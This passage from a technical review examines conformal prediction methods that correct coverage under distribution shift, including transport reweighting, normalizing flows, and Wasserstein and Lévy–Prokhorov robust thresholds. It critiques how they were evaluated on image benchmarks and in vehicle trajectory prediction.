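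During training, they weight the calibration scores to match the inputs of each source and measure the W_1 distance between the weighted scores and that source's actual scores. They add these k distances, multiplied by a constant β, to the usual prediction loss. For one-dimensional scores, W_1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so gradient methods can minimize it. At test time, they estimate the likelihood ratio from unlabeled test inputs and use the (1 − α)-quantile of the weighted calibration scores as the threshold.

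The penalty makes the scores more alike across sources, but it also makes the model less accurate. The resulting prediction sets were always larger than those from ordinary conformal prediction or from weighting alone.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on six regression datasets: airfoil noise with artificially altered labels, traffic speeds in three places, and influenza cases in US states and Japanese prefectures. The airfoil data had three sources and the others had ten. The coverage gap averaged 3.2 percentage points over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. The method's prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, which chooses a threshold high enough for every mixture of the sources.

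This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because only the worst-case method is designed never to fall below the target. A gap of 3.2 points can mean 86.8% coverage at a 90% target. The average also includes targets as low as 10%, which few users would choose. Xu and colleagues also used different values of β, from 1 to 20, for different datasets and targets.

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same guarantee. Let α_D be the largest coverage gap for any single source at the chosen threshold. Coverage on every mixture is then at least 1 − α − α_D. With α = 0.1 and the worst-case method calibrated to this lower level, the penalized model's sets were still 26.9% smaller on average. But they were about the same size on the Seattle data and larger on the airfoil data, which had five input features and only 500 calibration points, making the likelihood ratios hard to estimate. Applying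 the worst-case threshold to the penalized model doesn't combine the advantages of both, because the model's larger errors raise that threshold too.

### The average gap over all targets

Correia and Louizos don't assume that the test distribution is a mixture of known sources. They work with the average coverage gap over all α between 0 and 1, which they call the total coverage gap. As α runs through this range, the threshold is equally likely to be any of the calibration scores. The total coverage gap is therefore at most

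E|F_P(S) − F_Q(S)|,

where S is a random calibration score. Replacing the density of S by its maximum L gives their earlier bound, L·W_1.

If all the exponential scores rise by 0.1, the expected coverage loss is 4.8 percentage points and L·W_1 is 10 points, but the loss at a 90% target is 1.05 points. The average overstates the loss at that target here. It can also understate it, as in the earlier uniform example.

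### Bracketing the unknown scores

F_Q is unknown without test labels. But a classifier can compute the score of every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. In the fox squirrel example, the scores range from 0.45 to nearly 1. Correia and Louizos collect the lowest score of each unlabeled test image in one distribution and the highest in another. The cumulative distribution functions of these two distributions, F_low and F_high, satisfy F_high ≤ F_Q ≤ F_low at every score.

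By the triangle inequality, |F_P − F_Q| is at most |F_P − F_high| + F_Q − F_high, and also at most |F_P − F_low| + F_low − F_Q. Averaging the two bounds cancels the unknown F_Q:

|F_P − F_Q| ≤ ½(|F_P − F_low| + |F_P − F_high| + F_low − F_high).

Averaging the right-hand side over the calibration scores gives a bound on the total coverage gap that needs no test labels. A tighter bound is possible, because |F_P − F_Q| can't exceed the larger of |F_P − F_low| and |F_P − F_high|. When F_P lies between F_low and F_high, this larger value can be as small as half the right-hand side.

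For an image classifier, these brackets are far apart. With a thousand labels, some label almost always has a score near 1, so F_high provides very little information. Correia and Louizos therefore also try a narrower pair. The lower bracket uses the scores of labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, as if these were correct, and the upper one uses the scores of labels drawn uniformly, as if the model's probabilities were uninformative. The true scores usually lie between the two, but this isn't guaranteed. If the model is underconfident, for example, the true scores tend to be lower than those of the labels drawn from its probabilities.

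### Reweighting the calibration scores

The bound then serves as a training objective for weights on the calibration data.

1. Compute the scores of the labeled calibration pairs, and the scores of all possible labels for the unlabeled test inputs.
2. Construct the lower and upper brackets from the test inputs.
3. Give each calibration score a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and estimate the density of the weighted scores.
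4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the bound, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Use the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold.

Blurred or noisy images usually make a classifier less confident, which raises even the lowest scores. The calibration scores are then too low to fit between the brackets, so the algorithm gives more weight to the higher ones. If the model stays confident while making more mistakes, the brackets hardly move and the algorithm barely changes the weights.

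The objective is also unreliable once the calibration distribution lies between the brackets. The right-hand side of the inequality is then F_low − F_high, regardless of F_P, so the weights can lower the bound further only by shifting density to scores where the brackets are close together. This shift may not bring the calibration scores closer to the test scores.

### Results on ImageNet-C and iWildCam

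Correia and Louizos tested the method on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at several severities, and on iWildCam, a wildlife photograph dataset whose test images come from different cameras. They used 300 labeled calibration images and 300 unlabeled test images to learn the weights. The table shows coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per prediction set in parentheses.

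| Threshold | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 3 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Transport weights, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Transport weights, randomly drawn labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
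| Calibrated on labeled test images | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

The transport weights recovered much of the lost coverage, and the brackets without a guarantee worked better than the guaranteed ones. Neither pair reached 90% coverage on iWildCam or at the worst severity. A more detailed table in the same paper shows somewhat lower average coverage for the transport weights on ImageNet-C, including 71.3% and 79.5% at severity 5.

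Coverage also varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. At severity 5, the guaranteed brackets raised coverage from 78.0% to 95.6% on brightened images, but on images with Gaussian noise it reached only 48.7%, up from 6.9%. When the shift is small, the method can overshoot and produce needlessly large sets, so Correia and Louizos recommend checking for a shift first. They also ran 1,000 optimization steps at severity 1 and 5,000 at severity 5, but a user normally doesn't know the severity.

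The last row shows that even perfect knowledge of the test scores wouldn't make the sets useful under severe corruption. Good coverage then requires sets containing about a third of the thousand labels, because the model has become inaccurate.

Kasa and colleagues' simpler method lowers the scores of all labels when the model is uncertain about the test images. It achieved 86.1% coverage at severity 5, but only 31.2% when Correia and Louizos also changed how often each class occurred. The transport weights did as well as before. On iWildCam, the same change nearly eliminated the benefit of the guaranteed brackets, which achieved 83.1% coverage compared with 82.5% for the ordinary threshold.

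Despite the method's name, the table's results use a bound that weights the difference between the distribution functions by the density of the scores, rather than the W_1 distance itself. The looser W_1 bound reduced the total coverage gap on iWildCam only from 13.2 to 12.5 points, while the density-weighted bound reduced it to 8.4 or 7.3. The W_1 bound did better at severity 1 and on a synthetic regression task.

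### Coverage at individual inputs

A method that restores 90% coverage on average may still cover some kinds of input much less often than others. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* uses transport to address this problem. It learns a map that makes the test data look like the calibration data, rather than bringing the score distributions closer together. The map is a normalizing flow, a neural network that can be run backward. One branch transforms the input and the other transforms the label, because only the input is known at test time. For each new input, the method works as follows.

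1. Transform the input so that it resembles a calibration input.
2. Build a prediction interval for the transformed input by conformalized quantile regression, which estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the label and adjusts both using calibration data.
3. Include every label whose transformed value falls in this interval.

If the transformed test data had exactly the calibration distribution, the coverage at each input would carry over to the test data, but both the flow and the quantile regression are approximate. The label branch is also limited, because a continuous invertible function of one number must always rise or always fall. The method therefore adds random noise as a second input, so the same test input can get a different prediction set each time.

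The theory behind the method bounds the average coverage gap at individual test inputs by

√(2κL)·(η·W_1 + ¼),

where W_1 is the distance between the calibration and test data, κ now measures how fast the score changes with the label, and L is the highest density of the scores at any single input. The constant η relates changes in the labels at each input to the overall W_1 distance. This bound doesn't vanish when W_1 is zero. With κ = L = 1, it is still 35 percentage points. The extra ¼ comes from replacing √w by w + ¼ and is unnecessary. Because the square root is concave, the same argument gives √(2κLη·W_1), which does vanish. The more serious limitation is that η can be infinite. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, η is finite only if the optimal transport plan leaves some inputs exactly where they are.

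The group tested the method on five regression tasks built from nine datasets, including bike rentals, traffic speeds and the length of stays in intensive care. Each task had three sources, and the test data were random mixtures of them. The group measured the largest deviation from 90% coverage in any slice of the input space with at least a tenth of the test data. The flow had the smallest deviation of the six methods compared, close to that of quantile regression without a shift. Its prediction sets were noticeably larger on three of the five tasks. A version that uses the source of each test point produced much smaller sets, but its coverage was slightly less even on some tasks. The flow also needs a fair amount of data, and on a protein dataset with nine features it did clearly worse with fewer than 750 examples per source.

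### What the estimates guarantee

A worst-case threshold is valid if the radius is large enough. Methods that estimate the shift have no radius to choose, but estimation errors can leave coverage below the target without warning. Deriving a guarantee from the estimates is difficult, even with test labels. Two samples of 300 scores from the same uniform distribution have an average W_1 distance of about 0.026. The square-root bound turns this distance into a possible coverage gap of 23 percentage points, although there is no shift.

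The bounds without labels are weaker still. For images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the total coverage gap after reweighting was 37.7 points, and Correia and Louizos calculated a bound of 44.5 points from the guaranteed brackets. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence, with 300 images from each distribution, adds at least 17 points to that bound. They say their bound for a single coverage target is so loose that it has limited practical use.

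To guarantee 90% coverage from the brackets alone, the user would have to set the threshold at the 0.9-quantile of the highest scores, which admits every label for about 90% of the images. No method can do much better without further assumptions, because the unlabeled images could have any labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of labeled test examples needed when nothing is known about how the two distributions are related.

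Replacing the missing labels with the model's own predictions doesn't solve the problem. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the predicted label always has the lowest score, so the threshold is too low. With the paper's score, the prediction sets contain at most one label, apart from ties, and coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy.

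A method can also combine estimation with a safety margin, as Rahaman and colleagues' traffic method does. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) uses a transport map to move labeled calibration data into the input space of the test data, then estimates the remaining mismatch and corrects for it.

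## What happens when these methods are tested on shifted data?

In experiments so far on noisy images, new cameras and turning vehicles, corrected thresholds mostly restored 90% coverage under mild shifts and failed under severe ones. However, the researchers usually set ε and ρ with help from the test data, which a user would not have. The experiments also can't prove that a future shift will lie in the chosen neighborhood.

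### Noise and wrong labels on MNIST and ImageNet

Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on clean images from ImageNet and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. They then disturbed the test data by adding independent noise, uniform between −u and u, to every color channel of every pixel and by replacing a random share p of the labels with the neighboring class. They normalized the images by their mean and standard deviation, so u = 1 presumably means noise of up to one standard deviation. They used the negative log-likelihood as the score and set a coverage target of 90%.

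They set ρ = p, and they set ε = 2u because a global Lipschitz constant was far too loose. With this score, adding ε to the threshold divides the minimum probability a label needs to enter the prediction set by e^ε.

| Wrong labels p | Pixel noise u | Local radius ε | Quantile level | Lowest admitted probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 91% | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 92.5% | 2.7 |
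| 5% | 1 | 2 | 95% | 7.4 |

In the last row, for example, if the 95% quantile corresponds to a probability of 2%, the corrected set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.27%.

Over 30 random splits of the data, the ordinary threshold lost more coverage with each increase in noise and wrong labels. The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold and the χ² threshold of Cauchois and colleagues both met the coverage target in all six combinations of dataset and setting. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the χ² sets were much larger on MNIST.

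We can learn little about the two kinds of ball from the difference in set size. Both methods compute a single threshold from the same score, and a higher threshold increases both coverage and set size. Two methods that reach exactly 90% coverage on the same test data must therefore produce the same sets, apart from random variation between calibration samples. The larger χ² sets on MNIST mean that the χ² threshold was higher than necessary. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the χ² radius by hand for each setting and report that coverage was so sensitive to the radius that they had trouble finding the smallest one that worked. They considered Cauchois and colleagues' procedures for estimating the radius complex and restrictive, and did not use them.

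The Lévy–Prokhorov method needed less tuning, because ρ = p and ε = 2u worked in every setting. But Aolaritei and colleagues also chose the multiplier 2 because it worked, and 2u is not a proven bound on the change in scores. It was enough for random noise, but an attacker with the same limit per pixel could probably raise the scores by far more than 2u, and the threshold would then no longer guarantee coverage.

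### New cameras in iWildCam

In a third experiment, Aolaritei and colleagues used a naturally occurring shift in iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs with 182 classes. They calibrated on images from the cameras that had supplied the training data and tested on images from other cameras, with different backgrounds, lighting, vegetation and animals.

Aolaritei and colleagues tried a grid of values for ε and ρ, because no sensor specification or known error rate suggests values here. They varied ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02, and measured test coverage for each pair. The pairs with exactly 90% coverage form a curve through the grid, along which a smaller ρ requires a larger ε. The prediction sets along this curve contained about 7 of the 182 classes.

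Finding the curve requires labeled images from the new cameras, and calibrating directly on those images gives sets of about the same size. The set size of 7 therefore mainly reflects the classifier and the score. When Correia and Louizos calibrated on labeled test images from the same dataset, their prediction sets had to contain 52 labels for 90% coverage. The classifier and score probably matter much more here than the correction.

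Aolaritei and colleagues conclude that Lévy–Prokhorov balls can capture real shifts even when nobody knows how to divide them into local moves and outliers. Their experiment shows only that a pair (ε, ρ) can reach 90% coverage at one threshold. If the shift lies in the ball (ε, ρ), the inequality F_Q(q) ≥ F(q − ε) − ρ holds at every score q, and the experiment checks it at only one. A pair that works at 90% could still fail at 95%.

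### Blur, noise and fog on ImageNet

Long and colleagues tested W∞ and Lévy–Prokhorov thresholds on three ImageNet-C corruptions (Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog), each at five severities. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 1,000 clean images and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. The score was one minus the label's probability. Under Gaussian noise, the ordinary threshold's average coverage fell from 87% at the mildest severity to 50% at the worst.

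They set ε = 0.008 for the W∞ ball and (ε, ρ) = (0.002, 0.02) for the Lévy–Prokhorov ball. They chose this pair so that the threshold of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% coverage on average at the mildest severity, a choice that again requires test labels. They also compared two ways of allowing for an unlucky calibration sample. One raises the quantile level by the Hoeffding term, which is 3.4 percentage points for n = 1000 and δ = 0.1. The other raises the threshold by 0.02, a radius they had tuned on unshifted data.

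The table gives their results for the mildest motion blur. Each threshold should reach 90% coverage in at least 90% of trials, except the two that guarantee coverage only on average. A trial is vacuous when its threshold exceeds 1.

| Neighborhood | Allowance for the sample | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median number of labels | Vacuous trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | average only | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
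| W∞ | Hoeffding | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| W∞ | tuned radius | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | average only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Hoeffding | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | tuned radius | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34.0% |

Without a correction, even a blur this mild left coverage below 90% in almost every trial. The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold with the average guarantee raised mean coverage to 90% and added an average of 0.7 labels to the prediction sets, but a quarter of the calibration samples still gave coverage below 90%. The Hoeffding version reached 90% in every trial, but its sets had almost three times as many labels. Much of that increase is avoidable, because Hoeffding's inequality sets the threshold at the 955th smallest of the thousand calibration scores, while the exact binomial calculation gives the same two-level guarantee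 with the 932nd.

The coverage in the last row looks strong only because a third of the trials produced vacuous sets, which always contain the true label. Counting those trials as 100% coverage implies that the other two thirds averaged about 95%. The Hoeffding version had higher coverage than that and produced no vacuous sets.

The third row also shows that the W∞ ball was too small. Without a shift, the same tuned radius of 0.02 reached 90% coverage in 90.6% of trials. If the blurred scores had been within a W∞ distance of 0.008 of the clean ones, adding another 0.008 would have kept the rate at about that level or above. Instead, the rate fell to 73%, far more than chance can explain over 200 trials. The shift was therefore outside the ball, and the guarantee did not apply. The W∞ threshold with the Hoeffding term still succeeded because its allowance for the calibration sample was large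 enough to cover the rest of the shift too.

### From straight driving to turning

Long and colleagues also tested a shift in their vehicle task, which uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded city traffic. The predicted position is where a vehicle would be if it kept its current speed and heading for six seconds. The prediction set is a disk around that position, and the threshold is the disk's radius in meters.

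Some shifts barely affect the prediction errors. The 90% quantile of the errors was 23.9 m in Boston and 23.7 m in Singapore, presumably because a vehicle's acceleration and turning matter more than the city. Long and colleagues therefore calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning, which raised the quantile from 20.2 to 29.7 m. The results below are averages over 1,000 trials, with the same targets as before.

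| Neighborhood | ε | ρ | Allowance for the sample | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | average only | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| W∞ | 8 m | – | Hoeffding | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| W∞ | 8 m | – | tuned radius | 92.3% | 99.1% | 31.5 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | 5 m | 0.05 | average only | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | 5 m | 0.05 | Hoeffding | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
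| Lévy–Prokhorov | 5 m | 0.05 | tuned radius | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 m |

All the corrections restored the average coverage. The disks are very large for city traffic, mainly because the predictor is crude. Its disks had a radius of 20 m even before correction.

The W∞ ball, with radius ε = 8 m, was again too small. The 90% quantile rose by 9.5 m, and no quantile can rise by more than the W∞ distance, so that distance was at least 9.5 m. Adding 8 m to the true 90% quantile for straight driving gives 28.2 m, but 90% coverage of turning vehicles requires 29.7 m. The method reached the target only because the allowance for the calibration sample added about 3 m. That allowance shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough calibration data the same ε would have given coverage below 90%.

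Long and colleagues infer from the table that the W∞ correction is tighter when a shift only changes the values of the scores, since it gave a radius of 31.1 m, compared with 36.7 m for the Lévy–Prokhorov correction. Most of this gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With ρ = 0.05, it leads to the 985th of the thousand scores, where the errors are sparse and each further rank adds more to the radius. The exact binomial rank is the 960th. Judging by the other radii in the table, that rank would have given a Lévy–Prokhorov threshold of about 31 m as well.

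### Why a larger ε can make the sets vacuous

The effect of choosing ε or ρ too large differs between experiments. For the image classifier, the ordinary threshold was typically about 0.96, judging by how often adding a small radius pushed it past 1, so an ε of 0.04 is enough to make the prediction sets include every label.

Raising ρ by the same amount has a milder effect, because the threshold is still one of the calibration scores. When Long and colleagues varied both parameters at the second severity, the median set size rose steeply with ε but only gently with ρ, as long as ε was small. They recommend covering most of the shift with ρ when the score has a maximum.

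With the distance score, each extra meter of ε adds a meter to the radius. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.05 increased the quantile from 20.3 to about 25.2 m, so one percentage point of ρ had about the same effect as one meter of ε. Long and colleagues call the two parameters interchangeable here because every combination that barely reached 90% coverage gave a radius of 30 to 31 m.

That last observation would be true of any score. Coverage on given test data depends only on the threshold, so all pairs (ε, ρ) that just reach the target lead to nearly the same threshold, whether or not the score has a maximum. The scores differ in how they respond to parameters that are too large. A slightly excessive ε makes the sets useless on the bounded score, whereas on the distance score the main problem is an excessive ρ, which raises the threshold quickly because the errors get sparser in the tail. Between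 the 95% and 98% quantiles, each percentage point already adds about two meters to the threshold.

Whether the sets become vacuous also depends on how the user writes the score. One minus the probability and the negative log-likelihood rank all labels in the same order, so they give identical ordinary sets and identical level corrections, but they respond differently to ε. Suppose a label needs a probability of at least 4% to enter the set. Adding ε to the threshold for one minus the probability lowers this requirement to 4% − ε, so every label enters once ε reaches 0.04. Adding ε to the threshold for the negative log-likelihood lowers it to 4% × e^(−ε), which always stays above zero. This is why Aolaritei and colleagues could use values of ε as large as 2. Using the logarithm doesn't guarantee smaller sets, though, because the same blur changes the two scores by different amounts, and the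 user has to find an ε that fits the new units.

### When the shift exceeds the budget

Long and colleagues kept ε and ρ fixed as the corruption worsened. The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold with the Hoeffding term satisfied the two-level guarantee at the two mildest severities for all three corruptions, but its success rate declined at higher severities. The success rate of the version with the tuned radius declined most slowly and was still roughly 40% at the worst severity, but that version succeeded there by returning vacuous sets.

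Choosing a larger ball in advance would not have solved the problem. Under the worst Gaussian noise, coverage at the ordinary threshold q was 50%. If this shift lies in the ball (ε, ρ), the formula for worst-case coverage requires

F(q − ε) − ρ ≤ 0.5.

A finite threshold for a 90% target also requires ρ below 0.1, so fewer than 60% of the clean scores can be at or below q − ε. The local radius ε must therefore exceed the difference between q, about 0.96, and the 60% quantile of the clean scores. This quantile is almost certainly below 0.92, because the classifier gives the true label a probability of more than 8% for most clean images. So ε exceeds 0.04, and the corrected threshold exceeds 1. Any Lévy–Prokhorov ball that contains this shift therefore produces vacuous prediction sets with this score.

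A ball large enough to contain the shifted distribution also contains far worse ones. When Correia and Louizos calibrated on labeled test images at the worst severity, the prediction sets still excluded about two thirds of the labels.

A user who expects anything from light to severe blur therefore has no good fixed choice of ε and ρ.

### Planning a route among moving vehicles

Rahaman and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating on synthetic data that match the observed traffic. Their controlled vehicle plans a short stretch of its route, drives the first step, then plans again. The planner predicts a path for every other vehicle and avoids a disk around each predicted position. Conformal prediction determines the size of the disks.

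The score for a drive is the largest prediction error over all times, prediction horizons and vehicles, after each error is divided by a fixed constant for its typical size. If the score is at or below the threshold, all the disks contain the true positions. With a 90% target, the vehicle therefore avoids collisions on at least 90% of drives, as long as the planner finds a route around the disks at every step, which is harder when the disks are larger.

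Rahaman and colleagues give formulas for f-divergence and Lévy–Prokhorov balls, but their experiments use only W∞ balls, with radius r. They simulated a two-lane corridor with the controlled vehicle and two others, in ten environments. From one environment to the next, the other vehicles headed for goals further to the side. A diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates synthetic data, learned the distribution of the prediction errors from five of the environments. The other five were new to it. During a drive, the planner measured the average sideways speed of the other vehicles and generated synthetic calibration scores to match. They compared four thresholds:

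- **Fixed calibration data, no correction.** When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, collisions were frequent.
- **Synthetic scores, no correction.** Some collisions still occurred, because the synthetic errors did not quite match the real ones.
- **Synthetic scores plus an estimated W∞ radius.** The vehicle almost never collided, and the disks reached 90% coverage in all ten environments.
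- **Synthetic scores plus a theoretical radius.** The results were about as good as with the estimated radius.

Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, because the vehicle could react to wrong predictions. Collisions happened only when another vehicle was far outside its disk, so the collision rate is a weaker test of the thresholds than coverage.

Rahaman and colleagues estimated r from trajectories in the test environment, using an algorithm they attribute to Aolaritei and colleagues, although one version of the Aolaritei paper leaves such estimates to future work. But a planner with several dozen trajectories from the right environment could calibrate on them directly. For an environment without such data, Rahaman and colleagues propose pooling data from the most similar known environments, which assumes that similar sideways speeds mean similar prediction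 errors.

The theoretical radius comes from an upper bound on the W_2 distance between the diffusion model's errors and the real ones. Rahaman and colleagues add this radius to the threshold as if it bounded the W∞ distance. This is not valid in general because W∞ is never smaller than W_2 and can be much larger. For the exponential scores used earlier, a W_2 radius of 0.1 requires a correction of 0.71. The threshold still reached the target coverage in the simulation, perhaps because the bound was loose enough to make up for the difference.

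Speed could be another obstacle. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores brought the total to as much as half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle takes a step every 0.125 seconds, so a half-second computation would last four steps.

The guarantee also assumes that the controlled vehicle's route does not change how the others behave. On a real road, a driver who sees a car pull out will brake or swerve, so the prediction errors depend on the plan that the disks helped to produce. Rahaman and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.
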